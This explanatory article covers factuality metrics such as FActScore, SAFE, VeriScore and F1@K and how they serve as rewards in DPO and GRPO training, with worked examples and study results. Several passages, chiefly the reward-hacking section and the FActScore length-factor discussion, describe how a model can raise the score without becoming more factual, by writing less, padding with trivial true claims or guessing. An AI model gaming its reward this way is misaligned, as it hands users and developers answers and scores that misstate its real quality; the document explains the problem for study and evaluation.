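# Atomic-claim factuality scores as a training reward for language models

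## How language models are trained on preferences and rewards

Large language models often state things that are false. One way to measure this is to split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim against documents such as Wikipedia. The share of claims that the documents support is the answer's factual precision. FActScore, a metric from 2023, made this procedure common. In the same year, researchers began to train models on such scores, at first by using them to pick the better of two answers as a training example. From 2025, they also computed the scores during training and used them as a reward. The aim is to reduce the model's false statements without making it less useful. How well this works depends a good deal on how the training method uses the scores to change the model.

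### Hallucination and next-word prediction

Claim scores target extrinsic hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements about the world, such as a wrong birthplace in a biography. Researchers distinguish this from intrinsic hallucination, where the output contradicts something the user supplied, as when a summary misreports its article. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. In practice, "unsupported" means unsupported by the documents the checker retrieves, so a true but undocumented claim can also count as a hallucination.

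Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that actually came next, whether or not those words are true. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but its loss is very high when the training text words the answer differently. Suppose this model gives the sentence in the text a probability of one in a billion. Its loss on that sentence is then about 20.7. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred continuations, many of which name the wrong city, has a loss of 4.6 if the sentence is among them.

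Language models would still make factual errors if their training data were cleaner. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid and invalid statements. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also argue that these errors persist after later training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score.

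### From imitation to reward

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, typically written by people, and continue next-word training on them. This teaches the model the form of a helpful answer, but SFT provides no way to mark a response as bad. It can even increase hallucination when the responses contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining, as Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) note in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, citing earlier work.

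Reinforcement learning does not need an example to copy. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes a response, and a reward function gives it a number. That number might come from a network trained on human judgements, from a program that checks the answer to a sum, or from a claim checker. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

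Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a response, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, generates $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.23.

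The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward is accurate. It also preserves some variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to the problem of maximising reward under this penalty, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the best policy produces the first about twenty times as often as the second when $\beta=0.1$, but only 1.35 times as often when $\beta=1$.

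### Preference pairs and DPO

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so much training data consists of preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, links such choices to a hidden reward:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

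Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The older recipe fits a reward network to the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the network. Solving the formula for the best policy for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model:

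$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. On a logarithmic scale, $g(y)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The loss computes $g$ for the preferred and rejected responses and multiplies each value by $\beta$ to give an implicit reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability for the recorded preference, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both values of $g$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then at $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63.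 Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit rewards still rank in the wrong order.

The DPO loss is the same whether a person or a program ranked the pair, so a claim checker can replace a human rater. However, the ranking does not record how far apart the responses were, so a pair with precisions of 0.9 and 0.3 looks the same in the data as a pair with 0.61 and 0.60. The loss also does not include the reason one response was preferred. If the more factual responses in a dataset also tend to be shorter, DPO trains the model to write shorter responses as well as more accurate ones.

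### GRPO

Reinforcement learning proper needs a baseline for judging whether a reward is good or bad for a given prompt. The long-dominant algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict this baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning, which drops the second network. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

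Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so their advantages (reward minus average) are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The update makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect. A response that scored 0.6 would have a negative advantage if the group's average were higher. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the prompt has no effect on the update.

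The original version then divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.21, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Some later work, including *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), leaves this step out. The choice may matter when the score is noisy, because rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give the same scaled advantages as the example above. An accidental difference of 0.01 then gets as much weight in training as a real difference of 0.3.

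In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so a true sentence and a false one in the same answer are encouraged or discouraged equally. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it usually includes the KL penalty directly in the loss.

### Offline and online training

DPO in its original form is offline: developers collect responses once, rank them, and train on that fixed set. GRPO is online because it scores fresh responses from the current model at every step. DPO can also run online, so the difference is more about timing than algorithm. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only how often the model that generates responses received the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user requests with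 a learned reward model. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares two answers, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons after a correction for length. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, GRPO to 75.2% and fully online DPO to 83.1%. DPO reached 81.6% when the generating model was updated every ten steps, so most of the gain did not require updating it at every step.

Online training is also more likely to find weaknesses in the reward, because it keeps drawing fresh samples. A claim checker might overrate some odd kind of answer that the starting model writes once in a thousand tries. A fixed dataset may contain no example of it, in which case nothing reinforces it directly. In online training, the first such answer sampled scores higher than the others in its group, so the model becomes a little more likely to write that kind of answer. More of them then appear in later groups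 and are reinforced again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step.

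### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving the purpose behind it. It happens because the score captures only part of that purpose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression, in which many different behaviours map to the same number and training drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. For example, one supported sentence and a page of supported sentences both have a factual precision of 1, but the single sentence is much easier to write.

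In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this holds only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant. Most scores can therefore be hacked in principle, though a particular training run may never reach the policies that raise the score while lowering the true reward.

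Over-optimisation occurs when more training against the score makes the real outcome worse. Gao and colleagues measured it in an artificial setting where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons to imitate it, then trained policies against these imitations. As the policies trained, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

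How far training should move a model from its starting point depends on the quality of the score. For reward models that learn from comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL. A claim checker is a different kind of proxy, whose errors come from faulty checks and from everything it doesn't measure, so there is no reason to expect exactly the same law to apply.

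DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model; *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to it. But a more thorough search does not always produce a worse model. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss function for online and offline training on four datasets. Quality rose and then fell in both cases, but online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. A thorough search finds real improvements as well as false ones, and the balance presumably depends on how good the score is.

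Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the sign of a hack is a score that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. Wahi adds that a hack can also raise the score and leave quality unchanged. Detecting either kind requires measuring quality separately from the score.

### Win rates as a measure of helpfulness

For factuality training, that second measurement is usually a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version. The tested model and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a language model judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. Some factuality studies use the model as it was before factuality training as the baseline, so a score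 of 50% means that training left helpfulness unchanged.

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that one GPT-4 model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. To control for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then set the length difference to zero. This adjustment changes the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, and raises the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

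The bias persists in some newer judges. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, but 57% when the researchers kept the lengths nearly equal. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to almost three times their length without making them better. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured the padded versions, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the short ones.

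Factuality training often changes how long answers are. If a model learns to write less, its raw win rate can drop because the judge prefers longer answers, even if readers lose nothing. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) observes that AlpacaEval's length correction needs both long and short answers from each model. AlpacaEval does not check that it has them, so the corrected estimate may be poor for a model whose answers have all become short. Win rates are also a poor measure of truth. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that even the best language models struggle to judge the factuality of a long answer unaided, so a fluent but false answer can win the comparison.

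## The FActScore metric and its successors (2023 to 2024)

Language models judge a single claim much better when they have a relevant document to compare it with. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built a metric on this. For a response $y$ with the atomic claims $A_y$, and a reference corpus $C$, they define

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,]$$

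$f(y)$ is the response's factual precision, the fraction of its claims that the corpus supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the corpus supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the corpus does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues used biographies and English Wikipedia because these assumptions nearly hold there.

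### From text to score

The automatic version splits a response into sentences and prompts InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to break each sentence into independent claims. For each claim, a search program finds the five most relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page. The verifier, such as ChatGPT, receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". The score is the share of claims the verifier labels true.

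Some versions add a second check, in which a separate model hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely the missing word is, given Wikipedia passages. The claim counts as supported only if it passes both checks. This helps when the verifier relies on its own associations instead of the passages. For example, the second check rejected the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. A verifier based on Meta's Llama had accepted it, apparently because of the name, although a passage described Oboh as a Canadian architect.

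FActScore leaves refusals out of its average. In the original study, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3% on the rest. If each refusal had counted as zero, it would have scored 50.0%. According to the software's PyPI page, *FActScore*, automatic detection of refusals is off by default, so the program may split an apology into claims and check those unless users turn detection on.

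The formula has no term for length, but the software adds one. The copy on uithub, a site that mirrors public code, multiplies the score of a response with $n$ claims by $e^{1-10/n}$ when $n$ is below ten. The factor is 0.90 for nine claims, 0.37 for five and about 0.0001 for one. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) explain in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* that this keeps one-claim answers from beating long ones that contain a few errors. There is no penalty from ten claims upwards, so a response with eleven safe, correct claims (100%) still scores higher than one with sixty claims and two errors (97%).

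### A worked example

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist. She was born in Kraków in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921."

| Claim | Wikipedia | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was a physicist | Physicist and chemist | Supported |
| Curie was a chemist | Physicist and chemist | Supported |
| Curie was born in Kraków | Born in Warsaw | Not supported |
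| Curie was born in 1867 | Born in 1867 | Supported |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics | Shared the 1903 prize | Supported |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Shared the 1903 prize | Supported |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Won the 1911 prize | Supported |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921 | Won the 1911 prize | Not supported |

Six of the eight claims have support, which gives a precision of 0.75. The length factor for eight claims is $e^{-0.25}\approx 0.78$, so the final score is 0.58. Two more true claims would raise it to 0.80, even if they were trivial. *Core* (2024) points out that repetition and uninformative claims easily inflate this kind of score.

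### Human scores for three models

Min and colleagues first computed the metric by hand. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine to a language model, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. These people covered five levels of rarity and four world regions. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, and freelancers corrected its lists. Other freelancers, recruited for their fact-checking experience, then marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost $4 to check. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

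InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. PerplexityAI lost some points because it copied irrelevant text from search results, and irrelevant claims count against the score. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. All three systems were less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning, so a model could raise its precision by stopping earlier.

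Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage had a modest effect. The researchers found support elsewhere on the web for three of 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT made about rare people.

### Accuracy on averages and on single responses

The automatic version costs about $1 per 100 sentences, or 8 cents for an eight-sentence biography. Min and colleagues report an error under 2%, where error is the gap between the human and automatic averages over all the biographies from one system, roughly 160 to 180 texts. They also measured how well the verifiers found individual unsupported claims, using an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected claims that were unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejected).

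| Verifier | Error of the average, in points (InstructGPT / ChatGPT / PerplexityAI) | F1 on single claims (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with passages and second check | 1.4 / 0.4 / 9.9 | 83.2 / 70.5 / 53.3 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 / 6.8 / 0.8 | 87.5 / 80.2 / 65.8 |
| Random guessing | 7.5 / 8.3 / 21.5 | 52.2 / 45.0 / 25.7 |

The error is below 2 points for all three systems only with the best verifier for each. The table also shows that the error in the average is a poor guide to the accuracy of single verdicts. Random guessing gets within 8.3 points of the human average for ChatGPT's biographies, nearly as close as the ChatGPT verifier, which is far better at identifying false claims. The ChatGPT verifier mostly errs by accepting unsupported claims, which raises its average, while the Llama verifier makes more mistakes but they largely cancel out.

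Training cannot rely on this cancellation, because both DPO and GRPO compare individual responses to the same prompt. Suppose a verifier has a 10% chance of getting each claim wrong, independently of the others. Chance errors then typically move the score of a 30-claim response by about 5.5 percentage points, but they move the average over 150 such responses by less than half a point. If one response has 20 supported claims out of 30 and another has 18, the verifier will tie them or rank them in the wrong order about three times in ten.

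Conversely, a verifier that scored every response ten points too high would fail a test that compares average scores, but it would still rank every pair of responses correctly. GRPO would remove this bias when it subtracts the group's average score. Errors damage training when they differ between responses to the same prompt, especially if they raise the scores of a kind of claim that the policy can learn to write more often.

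Later checks have mostly tested averages again. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared four open models, used as verifiers, against the original human labels. The averages from Google's Gemma were 1.7 to 6.3 points away from the human ones, and those from Olmo, a fully open model, were 10.9 to 24.6 points away. The study then rescored biographies from ten models, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims. The new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the original ones but were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, while the two estimators that Min and colleagues recommend had given it 73.1% and 59.9%. FActScores from different verifiers are therefore not comparable, even when the ranking of models is stable.

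Even text taken straight from the reference corpus does not always get a perfect score. When Chataigner and colleagues used a small Mistral model to verify English Wikipedia summaries against themselves, the scores were typically between 90% and 100%.

Human checkers also disagree more when the material is less tidy than biographies. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of its authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic labels matched the human ones with a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims (kappa 0.50), and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. Agreement among experts who checked AI-written news for *NewsBench* (2026) was 0.39 on a similar scale. They differed mostly over how strict to be, such as how much evidence a statement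 about "most states" needs. Such material may have no single correct label for a verifier to reproduce.

### SAFE, LongFact and F1@K

FActScore checks only the claims a response makes, not what it leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

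In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced a prompt set called LongFact, a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), and a combined score that takes length into account. GPT-4 wrote LongFact's 2,280 prompts, which ask for long answers about particular objects or concepts across 38 topics, including chemistry, the arts and historical events. SAFE uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It splits the response into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops those irrelevant to the prompt, writes and runs search queries, and asks a language model for a verdict (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025).

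Web search can find support for true claims that Wikipedia leaves out, but it is slow and expensive. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4, and that the prompt templates for rewriting and relevance alone cost about $1.70. Search results also change over time. For reproducibility, *IUQ* (2026) used only 50 LongFact prompts that have their own Wikipedia entries, and checked the answers against Wikipedia.

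The combined score, F1@K, balances precision against the number of supported claims. If a response has $n$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, then

$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is 0 when $S=0$. $K$ is the number of supported claims at which recall counts as perfect. This is a loose kind of recall, since any $K$ supported claims will do, whether or not they include the facts that a good answer needs.

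The choice of $K$ can decide which response wins. Compare a short response with 18 supported claims out of 20 (precision 0.90) and a long one with 48 out of 64 (precision 0.75):

| K | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

$K$ also determines how much a model gains by guessing. When $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(n+K)$, and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short response at $K=64$, that threshold is only 21%, so adding a claim that is probably false can still raise the expected score. At $K=16$ the response has full recall, and an extra claim helps only if its chance of being supported is above 90%.

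Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted per response across all the tested models in each domain. A model's score can therefore change when the researchers add another model whose responses contain more claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of supported claims. If those medians are 40 and 24, the short response above scores 0.60 with the first definition and 0.82 with the second.

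For these reasons some authors, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, report precision and the number of supported claims (the detail level) separately. The number of supported claims does not depend on $K$ and keeps rising where $R_K$ stops at 1. It also shows whether precision rose because the model wrote less, which a single combined score can hide. On its own, however, it does not show how many claims a good answer should have.

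### VeriScore

FActScore and SAFE are designed to turn everything in a response into claims. This suits biographies, but ordinary answers also contain advice, comparisons and hypothetical examples. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims to check. SAFE also split one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

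VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then searches Google using each claim as the query and gives the verifier up to ten results, each with a title, a short snippet and a link. The final score is the average F1@K within a domain.

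Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the bad claims, though Song and colleagues say it also removes good ones. The number of verifiable claims per sentence varied with the task as one would expect, from 0.03 in short stories to 2.08 in biographies.

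For the verification step, people labelled 320 claims using the search results and judged 176 to be supported. The results contradicted only nine of the other 144; the rest were inconclusive, often because no result mentioned part of the claim. VeriScore puts all 144 in one "unsupported" category. As a training signal, it would penalise a true but obscure statement as much as an invented one, which would push a policy towards facts that are easy to find online. Checking every claim with a web search is also slow, so *VeriFastScore* (2025) later introduced a faster version.

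### Different ways to split the same text

Splitting the same text into claims differently can change its score. If the program had kept each date with its event in the Curie example, it would have produced five claims: physicist, chemist, born in Kraków in 1867, the Physics prize in 1903 and the Chemistry prize in 1921. Three of these have support, so precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.60, and the score with the length factor would fall from 0.58 to 0.22.

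Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, using the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 language models. With the text and verifier fixed, the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the splitting method. The lowest value came from a method that used a grammatical parser and then had a language model turn the fragments into sentences. Only 86% of its claims followed from the original text, and some were odd, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. GPT-4 ranked first with FActScore's own splitting method but third with the parser-based method, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

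The methods that prompted a language model directly gave much closer precision scores, from 33.0% to 35.3%, but their claim counts varied widely. One produced 20.2 claims per biography and another 43.5, yet both had an average precision of 33.0%. Precision is therefore fairly robust to a reasonable change of method, but the number of claims can double, which also changes F1@K unless researchers choose a new $K$.

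Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that a response is not penalized for claims the splitting model added. With FActScore's own splitting method, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. Discarding these claims does not remove the splitting model's randomness. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. A second run could therefore reverse which of two responses with similar precision is preferred in a DPO pair.

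## The first preference pairs chosen by claim scores (late 2023)

Min and colleagues built FActScore to compare finished models. A few months later, Tian and colleagues used it to produce training data. Their method, factuality tuning, samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains the model with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The method needs no human labels, and the trained model needs no search engine when it answers users, because claims are checked only during training.

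The study appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and as a revised paper at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. The revision has larger test sets and different results. Figures below come from the revised paper unless the text names the preprint.

### From prompts to preference pairs

The training prompts ask for short biographies of 288 well-known people and for answers to six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, such as the common symptoms of a stroke. All the people and conditions have Wikipedia pages, since FActScore needs an article to check against. Llama-1 7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers put a few example answers in its prompt.

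GPT-3.5 then extracted the claims from each response, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking decided whether Wikipedia supported them. The response's score is its factual precision. Within each prompt, the researchers compared every response with every other, marked the one with the higher score as preferred, and dropped ties. With $m$ prompts, $n$ responses to each and $k$ ties, the number of pairs is

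$$m\binom{n}{2}-k=\frac{m\,n(n-1)}{2}-k$$

Ten responses per person make 45 pairs, so 288 people give 12,960 biography pairs before removing ties. The preprint used 296 people, which gives 13,320. The 900 medical prompts have 15 pairs each, or 13,500 in total.

The biography pairs come from only 2,880 texts, so they contain less information than their number may suggest. In a group of ten without ties, the best response is preferred in all nine of its pairs, but the fifth-best is preferred in five and rejected in four, so training pushes its probability both up and down. The method also sets no minimum gap between the two scores, so verifier errors will have decided some of the closest pairs. Still, automatic scoring saves a lot of labor. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography, so checking all 2,880 by hand would take them 432 hours.

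Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the sampled responses, good and bad. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for DPO and the main baseline. It was trained on the same texts as the final model, so any difference between the two comes from the preferences. The researchers trained Llama-1 7B and Llama-2 7B this way. They describe sampling responses only from Llama-1, so Llama-2 was apparently trained on Llama-1's responses too.

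### Scoring without a reference corpus

Tian and colleagues propose using a model's confidence instead of Wikipedia for the many subjects that have no reliable reference corpus. They rely on earlier findings that large language models are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right.

GPT-3.5 extracts the claims as before and turns each one into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question has to be specific because a vaguer one, such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", might draw answers like "basketball" and make the model seem less certain of the claim than it is. Llama-1 7B answers each question 20 times. A program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring very common ones such as "the", and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The response's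 score is the average over its claims, and the rest of the method stays the same. The researchers call the resulting model FactTune-MC, for model confidence, and use the name FactTune-FS for the model trained with FActScore.

If 14 of the 20 answers give 1955 as someone's birth year and six give 1953, the claim scores 0.7. A variant called FactTune-EC instead uses the sum of the squared shares, here $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. If the model is well calibrated, this sum is the probability that a randomly drawn answer is right.

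*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in both scores: neither depends on what the response said. If a biography says that Ma plays the flute and all 20 answers are "cello", the false claim gets a perfect score. The method can therefore teach a model to write about things it knows well, but it cannot distinguish an accurate biography from an inaccurate one that covers the same topics. A misconception that the model repeats consistently also scores well.

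Confidence scoring also takes a lot of computation. For $m$ responses with $f$ claims each, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues count about $2mf$ calls to GPT-3.5 and $20mf$ extra samples from the base model, so ten biographies with 20 claims each would need about 400 calls and 4,000 samples. Tian and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation and doesn't use GPT-3.5. It finds names and similar terms in the response and has the model fill them in again. On Llama-1 biographies, its precision was 74.2%, compared with 81.9% for the full method.

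In their preprint, Tian and colleagues also tried grouping the answers with GPT-3.5, assuming it would recognise different wordings of the same answer. This gave 79.4% precision on biographies, compared with 84.0% for simple word matching. They suspect that GPT-3.5 does more damage to the rankings because it errs in both directions, while word matching always errs in the same one.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, show the model each question with the claim and ask whether the claim is true, so the score depends on what the response said. The model was overconfident at first. After the researchers trained it to judge whether answers were right, DPO on its scores raised the FActScore of Llama-1 7B from 30.7% to 38.3%, and that of Llama-2 7B from 40.5% to 46.5%.

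### Results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues tested the models on 125 new people and 100 new medical conditions, with one question per condition. They counted correct and incorrect claims with FActScore. For the medical answers, GPT-3.5 also judged whether each claim was relevant, and only relevant claims counted as correct. They skipped this step for biographies because nearly all the claims were relevant.

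Two of the baselines change how the SFT model generates text without training it further. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the model's internal activations in a direction that the researchers associated with correct claims using FActScore labels. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) chooses words by comparing the predictions of different layers. The third baseline is Llama-2-Chat, an assistant that Meta trained on human preferences.

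| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Precision | Medical: correct / incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 SFT | 13.5 / 6.5 | 69.6% | 10.0 / 6.9 | 60.0% |
| Llama-1 ITI | 13.7 / 5.2 | 73.0% | 10.3 / 8.0 | 53.8% |
| Llama-1 DoLa | 12.4 / 4.7 | 73.7% | 9.2 / 5.6 | 64.0% |
| Llama-1 FactTune-FS | 14.5 / 3.7 | 81.2% | 12.6 / 4.2 | 74.6% |
| Llama-1 FactTune-MC | 9.7 / 2.4 | 81.9% | 11.5 / 5.6 | 66.8% |
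| Llama-2 SFT | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2 ITI | 13.3 / 5.6 | 71.2% | 9.4 / 4.3 | 69.0% |
| Llama-2 DoLa | 13.3 / 6.5 | 68.4% | 9.9 / 6.1 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Llama-2 FactTune-FS | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Llama-2 FactTune-MC | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |

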